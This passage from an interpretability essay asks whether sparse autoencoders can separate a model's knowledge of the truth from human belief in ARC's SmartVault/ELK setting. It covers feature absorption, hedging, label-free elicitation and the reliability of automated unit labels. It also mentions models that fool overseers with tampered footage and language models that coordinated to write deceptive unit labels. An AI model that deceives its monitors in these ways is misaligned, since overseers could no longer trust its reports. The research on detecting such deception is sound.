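With separate encoder weights, the outcome is even less predictable. Suppose the merged unit has encoder weights $pa + qc$. Any $p$ and $q$ that add up to $\sqrt{2}$ give the same activation on $a + c$ and therefore the same loss. If $q = 0$, the unit does not activate on a tampered scene, like a direct translator, and if $p = 0$, it activates at full strength, like a human simulator. Training on normal scenes cannot distinguish these cases, just as correct labels cannot distinguish the two reporters. Plain gradient descent would not settle it either, because each update to the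 encoder points along $a + c$, so the difference between $p$ and $q$ stays at its random initial value.

In this example, separating truth from belief depends on the training data including cases where the two disagree. Nobody has to recognise these cases, which is an advantage over labelled training, but they can't be too rare. If one scene in 10,000 is tampered with, leaving out the unit for $c$ adds only about 0.00005 to the average error, and an SAE with a limited number of units could probably lower its loss more by using that unit for something else.

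Experiments on unfamiliar inputs give some support to the worry. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) withholds certain combinations of active concepts from training, much as this example leaves out inputs with $c$ but not $a$, and reports that both linear probes and SAEs fail to generalise to them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) likewise notes that the reconstruction loss gives no explicit guarantee about how units behave outside the training distribution.

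### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs trained on language models show the same pattern as the merged dictionary, in which a general unit stays inactive on some of the inputs it should cover. They named it feature absorption. It arises when concepts form a hierarchy, where a child concept is present only when its parent is. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can use one fewer active unit by adding the "starts with S" direction to its unit for "short" and leaving the general "starts with S" unit inactive on that word. In the vault example, belief is the parent and truth is the child, because in every scene with a diamond, the viewer believes it is there.

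The paper proves that absorption lowers the loss for two perpendicular concepts. Let $f_1$ be the parent's direction, $f_2$ the child's, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent's unit still writes $f_1$ but reads $f_1 - \delta f_2$. The child's unit reads $f_2$ and writes $f_2 + \delta f_1$. Reconstruction is then perfect for every $\delta$, and the expected L1 cost of the two units is

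$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent is present alone. If the concepts ever occur together, more absorption means a lower cost. At full absorption the cost of an input with both concepts falls from 2 to 1. It falls only to $\sqrt{2}$ in the vault example because there the directions have to keep a length of one. The proof compares dictionaries within this one family, so it does not show that full absorption is the best of all possible dictionaries.

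Small simulations gave the same result. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four units on data made from four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one. When they made one concept occur only with another, the SAE showed absorption between those two and still recovered the others. Absorption persisted in a larger simulation with a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 term.

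In real life, truth and belief do not form a strict hierarchy, since people sometimes doubt things that are true. A further simulation covers a similar case, in which the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. Absorption became partial, and the parent's unit fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. The unit is less misleading in this case, but its strength still depends on a concept it is not supposed to track.

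### The first-letter experiment

In their main experiment, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes to read that letter from the activations at the word. Then they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model with about 16,000 or 65,000 units each, and picked the unit in each SAE that aligned best with each letter's probe.

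None of the SAEs matched the probes. When few units were active per input, the letter units tended to be right when they fired but missed many words. With many active units, they tended to miss fewer words but were wrong more often when they fired.

One SAE at layer 3 has a unit that looks like a good detector of words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often it is right when it fires with the share of S words it catches, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short", where a unit specific to that word fires instead. The "short" unit's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe direction as the S unit's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much along the probe direction as the S unit does when it fires.

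The researchers then checked whether the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" unit to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other unit. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" unit, setting the unit to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using information about the first letter while the unit that appeared to represent it was inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw the general lesson that an inactive unit is no reason to conclude that the information is absent.

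To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main units for the letter. They counted a case as absorption only if a single other unit had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and had a direction that partly matched the probe's. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. It also occurred in the SAEs they trained on two other models, including some TopK SAEs.

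This is strong evidence that absorption is real, and the count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several units share the absorbed direction or the main unit fires weakly. It is much weaker evidence about truth and belief, because all the measurements concern spelling, where a hierarchy between a word and its first letter is guaranteed. The researchers could also find the gaps because they knew the right letter for every word. For a unit that seemed to mean "the diamond is present", nobody would know the right answers for the scenes that matter most.

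### Attempts to remove absorption

Bussmann and colleagues proposed the Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested dolls. It contains a series of dictionaries, each made up of the first $m$ units of the whole, and training adds together their reconstruction errors:

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ units, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes. A general unit near the front must still fire on inputs that a specialised unit further back also covers, because the smaller dictionaries have to reconstruct those inputs without the specialised unit. In a simulation with known concepts, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the concepts almost exactly. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had much lower absorption rates but slightly worse reconstruction.

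But small dictionaries tend to mix concepts within a unit, which is called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single unit on two concepts, one of which occurred only with the other. The unit's direction was a mixture of the two, because an imperfect reconstruction of both has a lower squared error than a perfect reconstruction of one. A higher sparsity penalty did not prevent the mixing. When the concepts were merely correlated, an SAE with a unit for each recovered them correctly, so hedging comes from a shortage of units. They also tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 units on Gemma-2-2B and found some hedging at every size, with much more in the small ones. A Matryoshka SAE has small dictionaries inside it, so it reduces absorption but increases hedging.

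In the vault example, if 99% of scenes are normal, the best single unit for the innermost dictionary points almost exactly along $(a + c)/\sqrt{2}$. Nesting would therefore put the mixture of truth and belief first, instead of a general concept as intended.

*C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to penalising an SAE for each input separately, and adds a penalty for using units inconsistently across inputs. It reports significantly less absorption without worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that nesting does not fully solve the problem. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) summarises the simulations to date and finds that ordinary SAEs generally recover known concepts in favourable conditions but fail in specific ways when the concepts form a hierarchy.

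Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when the price of sparsity alone is enough to erase a distinction. They use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which several related concepts such as apple, banana and pear lose their separate units to one shared unit for fruit. Suppose each concept is the shared direction plus a perpendicular part of its own, of length $\alpha$, and $k$ of them are present at once. If every active unit costs $\lambda$, separate units cost $k\lambda$ and leave no error. The shared unit costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared unit is therefore cheaper when

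$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With two concepts present and $\alpha = 0.5$, this happens once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. Direct calculations of the loss on simulated data agreed with the formula to within 15% in all 30 settings, which mostly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs came close to the predicted switch in 12 of 16 settings. In SAEs for a small language model, Pythia-160m, the directions of related units also followed the predicted ordering, and did so again on held-out word families. The team chose this measure only after finding that its preregistered one depended mainly on family size.

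The formula implies that a distinction can end up in the reconstruction error if it changes the activation only slightly, even when the training data contain every combination of concepts. In the vault example, a predictor might represent a tampered scene and a normal one almost identically, apart from a small component that records the theft, and a sparse enough dictionary could leave that component out.

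## The case that training without labels removes the pressure to imitate people

A sparse dictionary can merge truth with belief or leave one out, but nothing a labeller wrote affects whether it does. Several researchers see this as a good reason to train without labels when people may be wrong about what they see.

### No human answer in the target

For the same 1,005 labelled scenes, five of which people mislabel, an investigator could train a sparse dictionary on the predictor's activations instead of training a reporter on people's labels. The target for each scene would be the activation itself, so reversing all 1,005 labels would not change the resulting dictionary if training began from the same random start. A reporter trained on the reversed labels would learn to give the wrong answer nearly every time.

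The dictionary can still contain a unit that tracks what a viewer would believe, but only if the predictor already represents those beliefs, as with a sparse linear readout. Likewise, the dictionary can contain a unit that tracks the truth only if the predictor already represents the truth.

The advantage should grow as models come to know more than people, because more labels will then be wrong, which penalizes the translator but doesn't affect the dictionary. In 2022 Collin Burns, who developed an early label-free method for finding truth in language models, argued that if a method works without human feedback, its success on questions people can check is some evidence about questions they can't. Human feedback becomes a worse training signal once questions are too hard for people, but a method that doesn't use it may not face any such change. He added that this inference could fail if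 more capable models represent different things. He guessed that the language models of the time represented only roughly what a human would say is true.

A dictionary also returns many candidates. If training produces the human simulator, the investigator has only one answer to each question and nothing to compare it with. A dictionary has thousands of units, so it can have one for belief and another for truth. It might even have a unit for something nobody thought to ask about, such as a screen in front of the camera. The interpretability researcher Tom McGrath called unsupervised learning "the only way to actually learn something new" in an exchange on X, which Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, copied into a forum discussion. McGrath was defending label-free methods in general, not sparse autoencoders in particular.

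### Discovering concepts and acting on them

The exchange followed some disappointing results. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether dictionaries help detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on requests that included some jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's refusals, and tested the probes on requests with different jailbreaks. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single dictionary unit couldn't fit the training examples, while one using about 20 units could but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

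Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that results like these concern only one use of a dictionary. They distinguish tasks where the researcher names a concept at the start and then acts on it, for example by detecting it in a text, from tasks where she doesn't know which concept she wants and uses the method to find it. They claim that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if they are worse than other methods at acting on known ones.

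The negative results that Peng and colleagues discuss all start from a named concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) did not beat classifiers trained on the raw activations, even when examples were scarce or labels were noisy. Wu and others tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat the SAE at making a model mention a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs do not improve detection because their reconstructions hold less information than the original activations, which leaves a classifier trained on the units with less to use.

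The no-target argument covers the choice of units, but not a labelled probe later fitted to them. The result with noisy labels therefore doesn't contradict it. A dictionary trained without labels failed to protect a classifier from wrong labels because the classifier itself still learned from them.

Peng and colleagues describe a method for finding what makes people click on news headlines. They train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, pick the units that predict clicks, and ask a language model to describe what the headlines that activate each unit have in common, using these descriptions as hypotheses. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, which included prompting a language model directly, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

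Their other main example comes from work by Lindsey and others on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A unit for "rabbit" was already active when the model had finished the first line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second. Experiments that intervened on the model supported this. To test for planning with a probe, a researcher would first have had to guess which word to look for.

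The distinction fits the evidence, although Peng and colleagues drew it after most of the results were in, and Movva also led the headline study. They don't present it as a strict rule, and they cite some encouraging results with known concepts. Smith and colleagues' tests also fit it. Their one success with dictionaries was noticing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless requests, such as brackets at the end, which nobody had specified in advance and which a probe could have used as a shortcut.

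Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher can't say in advance that it answers her question. She may understand surprise, for instance, without knowing that it predicts clicks. This gives the position less support in the SmartVault case than one might expect. The question "Is the diamond in the room?" already specifies its concept, so answering it on each new scene is a detection task, and dictionaries have done worse at detection. Discovery would instead help researchers learn whether the predictor has a variable that tracks the camera's view separately from the room.

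Peng and colleagues also argue that an unreliable unit does little harm in discovery, because researchers can test the concept without it. If a unit leads them to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can mark which headlines are about protests and count the clicks. This check fails for the vault, because an investigator who thinks she has found the unit for the diamond would have to mark which scenes contain one, and she would mark the tampered scenes wrongly.

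### Overseeing a model without the right data

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the Google DeepMind tests and the 113-task study, also thinks dictionaries have done best at discovery. In the exchange that Marks copied, Nanda recalled that researchers had originally hoped dictionaries would find things nobody anticipated, represent them crisply, and break a model's activations down completely. He said the first of these hopes "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone". He counted the probing results against dictionaries because people need to detect harmful intent and linear probes do it well.

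Marks replied that the tests did not measure what Nanda took them to measure. Even a perfect dictionary might not give sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. This seems right, because a labelled probe can do well by combining many directions that the model never uses as one concept. A reader in the same discussion argued that the tests were unfair to dictionaries, which may find concepts the model actually uses. If the model's nearest concept to harmful intent differs slightly from the benchmark's, a faithful dictionary will score badly. The reader proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

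Marks puts less weight on discovery than Nanda does. He estimated that about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He expects most of it to come from "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". One of his examples is distinguishing between what ARC calls a direct translator and a human simulator.

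His *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* (2025) explains why ordinary training can't deal with the human simulator. Suppose that every X-ray showing pneumonia in a training set comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another. A classifier may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Researchers could fix this by adding X-rays of healthy and sick patients from both hospitals, though getting them might be very expensive. They can also collect scenes on which a direct translator and a human simulator would give different answers, but they can't tell which answer is right. Marks therefore proposes cognitive oversight, his term for judging a model by whether it performs the desired computation. He still expects standard training to beat interpretability when a problem is easy to see in a model's behaviour.

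This version of the position does not depend on a complete dictionary. Marks says he was always happy to treat SAEs as a fancy form of clustering with a loose link to the model's mechanisms, and he doubts that exhaustive understanding is worth much more than approximate understanding. So an incomplete dictionary could still be useful, as long as it isn't missing the unit that matters.

Another reader asked Marks whether the problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating the missing data as into interpretability. That is a fair challenge for X-rays. It is weaker when nobody can label the data, but it's an open question how often that will happen.

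### Burns's short list of candidates

The hope that label-free training can avoid human error is older than the work on SAEs for language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues note that a model trained on human text or human ratings can repeat people's errors or make errors people can't detect. They propose searching the model's activations for what it knows. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation should get opposite answers.

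Burns saw that "what a human would say" also passes this test, so the search might find human belief instead of truth. He argued in 2022 that few other features would pass it. Representing whether a claim is true, and whether a person would think so, may help a model answer a question. Representing whether Bill Gates in particular would think so is unlikely to help unless the prompt mentions him. One could find one feature that behaves consistently, then look for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until none are left. If the model's own view is among these features, one would then need to identify it.

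Burns measured the remaining work in bits, each a yes-or-no choice that halves the list of candidates. He usually imagined one to three bits, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would make little difference. Picking one unit from a dictionary of about 65,000 takes 16 bits. Labels from scenes that people judge correctly could rule out nearly all of those units, because most have nothing to do with diamonds. But such labels can't supply the last bit, which distinguishes a unit for truth from a unit for belief, and ARC's problem is about that distinction.

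He also suggested a way to settle it without labels. On a question too hard for people, the feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should give a confident answer. This could work for an unsolved problem in mathematics, but it would fail in the SmartVault. There, the thief's screen makes the viewer confident that the diamond is safe, so both features would give confident answers.

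One reader of Burns's argument replied that the main question is how simply a model represents the truth, not whether the training uses labels. If the truth is a single direction, a supervised probe trained to favor simple answers should find it too. This is a good objection to treating label-free training as sufficient, but there is still a case for using it. A model may represent human belief as simply as it represents the truth, and then which one the supervised probe finds depends on the labels.

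*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a later paper by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns and Marks, reported a label-free algorithm that was competitive with training on human labels. The tests covered common misconceptions, checking mathematical answers and judging helpfulness. This is good evidence that labels can be unnecessary. It is much weaker evidence about questions that people get wrong, because people could supply the labels used for comparison.

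### What the position claims and what would refute it

The claim that training a dictionary creates no pressure to match people's answers is hard to dispute, given the loss, but it covers only that stage of training. The language model has by then already learned from human writing, and perhaps from human ratings. Its activations may therefore represent what people believe in more detail than what is true, and a faithful dictionary would reproduce that imbalance.

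The position also doesn't include the claim that anyone will recognise the correct unit. Marks's team had repaired a classifier by removing units that people could easily see were about gender. But in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (2024), Marks himself expected the same approach to fail on a unit for "true according to smart humans", because telling it from a unit for "true" might be as hard as the original problem.

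To refute the claim about pressure, someone would have to show that human judgements affect the dictionary that researchers end up with, perhaps through how they select it. Smith and colleagues compared their dictionaries partly by how well a language model could describe the units. If choosing dictionaries by such scores regularly kept units for human belief and lost units for truth, human concepts would shape the result even though the loss used no labels.

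The claim about many candidates is easier to test. Researchers could take a model in which they know that truth and belief differ, and use labelled probes to confirm that its activations contain both. If dictionaries of many sizes, at many layers, then kept belief and lost truth, having thousands of units would not help. Smith and colleagues provide partial evidence, though they did not test truth against belief. Linear probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests than probes on the original activations, so the dictionary had probably discarded something relevant to harmful intent.

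The claim that dictionaries are especially good at discovery would fail if simpler methods found the same things. Kantamneni and colleagues report that simple methods did about as well as SAEs at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data. Marks concedes that searching the training data by meaning worked well in an exercise where investigators had to uncover a model's hidden objective. The headline study is evidence for the claim because its SAE beat several alternatives, but its target was a click count that anyone could check.

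## The case that the failure returns when people name what the dictionary finds

A trained dictionary outputs numbers. On one scene, unit 4,017 might fire at 2.3 and unit 12,950 at 0.8. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether the diamond is in the room. Someone has to decide what the units mean, and the human simulator can return at this step.

### Two maps

Write $v(x)$ for the predictor's activation on scene $x$. The encoder $E$ turns it into unit activations, and a naming map $N$ turns those into an answer in words:

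$$r(x) = N\big(E(v(x))\big)$$

The argument that training without labels creates no pressure to imitate people applies to $E$ but not to $N$, because people make $N$ by looking at scenes and deciding what those scenes have in common. If people misjudge the scenes, they can misname the units, however good $E$ is.

Marks's doubt about telling "true" from "true according to smart humans" concerns $N$. In *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, he imagines two classifiers of factual statements. One answers according to what a model that knows more than any person judges to be true, and the other according to what smart humans think is true. They give the same answers on every statement that people can judge reliably. Marks assumes, though he thinks this unrealistic, that a dictionary captures everything important the model computes. He expects that researchers could then find the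 units each classifier uses, but that their attempt to interpret those units would "completely fail".

His reason is that researchers understand a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes. This is evidence about behaviour, which failed to separate the two classifiers. A unit for truth and a unit for human opinion fire on the same easy statements. They differ on some hard statements, but nobody knows which of those are true.

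Marks doesn't consider this argument conclusive, since he and his co-authors had already repaired a classifier by inspecting its units. He is also more hopeful about cases like the SmartVault, where a classifier that predicts what the cameras will show has to depend on the cameras in every scene. A unit about cameras may be much easier to recognise than a unit about human opinion.

### How a unit gets its label

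Dictionaries are too large for people to label, so researchers usually use a language model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a widely used procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) through the model being studied and recorded where each unit fired. They then showed another language model 40 short passages that activated the unit, with the active tokens marked, and asked what the passages had in common. One unit fired on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

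A language model then acts as judge. It reads the label and predicts which new passages will activate the unit. The judge may have to predict how strongly the unit fires on each token, or only whether it fires anywhere in the passage. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives a simple formula for the second kind of score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

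Here $y_m$ records whether the unit fires on passage $m$, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's prediction. The score is the share of the $M$ passages on which they match.

The judge makes the prediction by deciding whether the label applies to the passage. For the label "the diamond is present", $\hat{y}_m$ is therefore the judge's belief about whether the diamond is present in scene $m$. With a human judge, this is $h(x)$, which was also the training label for ARC's reporters.

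People misjudge five of the 1,005 scenes in the earlier set. If the dictionary has one unit that tracks the truth and another that tracks what a viewer would believe, the label "the diamond is present" fits the belief unit in all 1,005 scenes and the truth unit in 1,000. Without the five misjudged scenes, the two units tie. An investigator who picks the unit that best fits the label will therefore either face a tie or wrongly pick the belief unit, as ARC found with reporters.

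The truth unit stays in the dictionary unchanged even if it gets a bad score, so someone can rename it later. Training a reporter on human answers, by contrast, may never produce the translator.

A language model might detect tricks that a human judge would miss, but people would then depend on it to report them honestly. This is the ELK problem again, with the judge in the predictor's place. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels for units.

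### Labelling the vault's two units

In the earlier two-direction example, the merged unit fires when the diamond is present, and the other fires only when the viewer is deceived. The labeller collects the scenes that activate the merged unit most strongly, sees a diamond in all of them and writes "diamond present". She does the same for the other unit. Its scenes all come from successful robberies, but the footage still shows a diamond, so she writes "diamond present" again.

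Scoring might reveal the mistake, but not what the label is missing. Suppose the test for the "deceived" unit uses 50 tampered scenes, where it fires, and 50 others, where it does not. Of the others, 25 are normal scenes with a real diamond and 25 show an empty room. A judge who uses the label "diamond present" to predict when the unit fires is right about the tampered scenes and the empty rooms but wrong about the normal scenes, for a score of 0.75. If tampered and normal footage look identical, no label that she applies by watching can score higher, because she has to give the same answer for both.

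In practice, the test would probably be easier to pass, because researchers often draw the inactive passages at random from a large body of text, and few of them would involve diamonds. If only one of the 50 inactive scenes showed a diamond, the wrong label would score 0.99.

The labeller could also compare the two units directly. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a system that finds pairs of units with similar directions and shows their examples together. An expert using it found one unit that fired on words starting with "sta" except "state", and another that fired only on "state". He judged the division arbitrary, although each unit's label was accurate. DECODE then leaves such pairs out of further analysis.

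The two vault units would probably end up in this group. Their directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, well above DECODE's default threshold of 0.40, and to anyone watching the footage they would seem to split "diamond present" arbitrarily. Feature absorption is common and leaves arbitrary gaps of this kind, so even an investigator who suspected the split was a clue could reasonably attribute it to absorption, and she might discard the one unit that detects tampering.

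### How accurate the labels are

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, thinks that many people overrate how explainable the units are. By his standard, a unit is explained only if people can follow some procedure that predicts it will fire when, and only when, it does. He gives several reasons why labels that look good fall short of this:

- Researchers often look only at the strongest activations. A unit can have very consistent top examples while its weaker activations make little sense.
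- A label may describe every example and still be far too broad. One neuron in GPT-2 seemed to respond to the word "stop", but most uses of "stop" did not activate it. It responded to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop".
- Some units fire only in one kind of text, such as financial news, but on words within it that seem random.

Gao expects the second problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their units become more specific. He suggests a stricter test, in which researchers replace every unit's activation with the value its label predicts, run the model with these predicted values and measure how much worse it performs. The test takes a lot of computation, and he predicts that nearly all existing dictionaries would do terribly on it.

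Showing the labeller a wider range of examples helps only partly. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the examples that activated a unit most strongly were often concise and specific but missed much of what activated it. They also found that drawing examples evenly from all activation strengths could produce labels too broad to be useful.

Later work has found units that fail in the way Gao described. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether new passages written to match a unit's label would activate that unit. Eight units with label scores above 0.9 did not activate on any of the passages written for them. Three of the eight may have stayed inactive because their passages opened with the relevant words. The study also found units with low label scores that responded reliably to matching text and looked interpretable.

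*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether labels still hold when a text's form changes but its meaning does not. It examined units in Gemma-3-27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a topic, such as "diseases and conditions". At layer 53, these units failed to fire on 7% of reworded English sentences but on 30% of Serbian translations. They failed on 35% of sentences in Serbian Cyrillic and 26% of the same sentences in Latin script, though only the letters differed. The labels were mostly accurate for the examples used to produce them, but they did not indicate that the units would fail on other forms of the text.

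Karne notes that choosing units by their response to English and Russian makes the gap with Serbian look larger, and that a more general unit may fire in place of the missing one. Even so, the result is close to the evidence required for the vault argument, because the labeller's label is right on common inputs and wrong on rare ones, and readers can't tell this from its wording.

The scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together these affected the scores more than the type of dictionary did. With most scoring methods, two random choices of examples produced lists of the ten best-scoring units that overlapped about as much as chance would predict. The study measured consistency, and even a perfectly consistent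 scoring method could give wrong labels high scores.

In the DECODE study, three experts put 45% to 51% of 16,384 units from Gemma-2-9B in the "well explained" category. These figures are rough, because each expert gave a final category to only about a hundred units by hand and a classifier extended those judgements, often poorly, to the rest. More usefully, Kim and colleagues found that when they relied on score thresholds alone, without human judgement, 58% of the units that their reference set classed as noise passed as well explained. One of the researchers made that reference set with help from a language model, so it is a careful opinion rather than ground truth.

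A poor label sometimes results from a flaw in the dictionary rather than a mistake by the labeller. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), labels for the 100 most important units of one Pythia-1.4B dictionary scored 0.551 at distinguishing passages that activate a unit from passages that don't, where 0.5 is chance. The score rose to 0.732 when the dictionary no longer had to represent the single dominant direction in the activations. Some bad labels may therefore disappear as dictionaries improve.

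These studies are good evidence against trusting a unit's label without further checks. They are much weaker evidence on whether labels favour human belief over truth, because none of them tested that. They also rely on judges who can tell whether a label applies, as a Serbian reader can when a sentence is about diseases. Someone watching the tampered footage can't tell that the diamond is gone.

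### Interpretations that make the teacher right

A critic who recast ELK in formal logic argues that the difficulty is more general than bad labels. In this framing, the teacher's answers are a set of sentences, and an interpretation assigns each word to some part of the predictor. Training looks for an interpretation that makes the sentences true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, but that interpretation need not be the intended one. The word "diamond" might refer to the predictor's representation of eggs. A translator could then report faithfully on whatever its words refer to and still be useless.

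Linear algebra gives a similar result for dictionaries. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 units and there are 1,005 scenes, none of whose lists of unit activations is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any set of yes-or-no answers about the scenes, even random ones, some weighting of the units reproduces every answer exactly. Agreement with the teacher is therefore no evidence of meaning when the interpreter can combine units freely.

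Limiting each unit to one short label removes most of this freedom, but a very simple wrong interpretation can survive. In the vault example, interpreting "the diamond is present" as "either unit is active" makes the viewer's answers true in every scene, including the tampered ones, while interpreting it as "the merged unit is active" makes her answers about the tampered scenes false. An investigator who trusts her answers will prefer the first interpretation.

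The critic also describes an interpreter that maps the teacher's words onto the predictor's model of the teacher. He sets this case aside as less fundamental, because not every predictor models people. It deserves more weight for language models, because they learn from what people write. As a partial remedy, he suggests following each of the predictor's variables from when it first appears in training, much as a name's history helps determine what it refers to. He would also train the reporter on interpretability experts' work, though he admits that the reporter would copy their systematic errors.

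### Where plausibility stops helping

An obvious reply is that nobody would take "diamond" to refer to eggs. When a reader asked how Marks could be sure of his labels, he gave the example of a unit that fires on female pronouns. The data might not rule out that the unit fires only when those pronouns refer to a nurse, but he called this "a bit of a crazy hypothesis". People reject the reporter that switches to "banana" after 2022 for much the same reason. Marks added that such hypotheses might be harder to rule out in larger models with subtler behaviour.

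The reply works well against scrambled interpretations, which are complicated and have nothing else to recommend them. It fails when two labels are both natural. Let $D$ be the examples that activate a unit, and compare the label $w_1$, "the diamond is present", with $w_2$, "a viewer would think the diamond is present":

$$\frac{P(w_1 \mid D)}{P(w_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid w_1)}{P(D \mid w_2)} \cdot \frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)}$$

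If people judge every example scene correctly, both labels predict the examples equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the labeller keeps her initial preference. Most people would probably choose the shorter label, "the diamond is present", for both the truth unit and the belief unit.

Judging labels by plausibility can also lead a labeller to reject the right one. The correct label for the "deceived" unit is something like "the footage shows a diamond that is no longer there". To a labeller who sees only ordinary-looking footage, this seems much less likely than "diamond present" or an arbitrary gap left by absorption. If the trick relies on something that human concepts don't cover, she may not think of the correct label at all.

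An example whose truth the investigator knows from another source would help. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, checked dictionaries for vision models with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. She could likewise stage two scenes with the same footage, removing the diamond in only one, and see which units change. A few such pairs might be enough to name the "deceived" unit, because she would not have to train anything on them. The name would apply to real robberies only if the same unit also fires on tricks she could not have staged.

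## The case that a dictionary does not recover the model's own concepts

An investigator may stage robberies and find a dictionary unit that responds to them, but she learns something about real robberies only if the predictor itself uses what the unit tracks. Several researchers doubt that dictionary units generally meet this condition. They suspect that a unit may represent only a pattern in the dictionary's training data or a by-product of the method, rather than the truth or a viewer's belief.

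### Compressing activations and using them

In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, StefanHex raises the concern that SAE features may not be the model's own. An SAE solves a compression problem. The small networks in the superposition experiments of Elhage and colleagues solved the same problem, so an SAE naturally finds the directions those networks use. A language model has a different task, and the best way to compress its activations need not match the variables it computes with.

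Suppose a model's training text excludes Wikipedia, and someone then trains an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes it. StefanHex expects the SAE to find a unit for Wikipedia's citation format, though nothing in its training would have led the model to dedicate a direction to that format. Training the model and the SAE on the same text would not fully solve this, because a concept can be common in the text without the model using it.

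StefanHex proposes a test in which someone is given five real units mixed with five made-up directions that have similar properties, and has to pick out the real ones by studying the model without the dataset. This is possible in the small networks because the weights visibly line up with the real directions. Nobody had shown that SAE units on language models pass the test, and StefanHex was worried, but not confident, that they would fail.

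In response to a similar worry, a defender of SAEs argued that predicting text rewards a model for learning nearly every regularity in it, so most clusters in the activations should correspond to something the model has learned. This is plausible for common patterns, but it is less helpful for determining which variables the model uses when several overlapping sets describe the same activations.

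### A thousand animals or fifty attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, gives a hypothetical example of such an overlap. A language model has a direction for each of a thousand animals, all within a fifty-dimensional space. Fifty attributes, such as furriness, size and tail length, span the same space. Some parts of the model use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others use the furriness direction to work out whether someone with allergies might have a problem. The model also uses the size direction for houses and economies.

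The model uses both sets of variables, but they are two descriptions of one vector. If $e_i$ are the animal directions and $s_j$ the attribute directions, the animal part of an activation is

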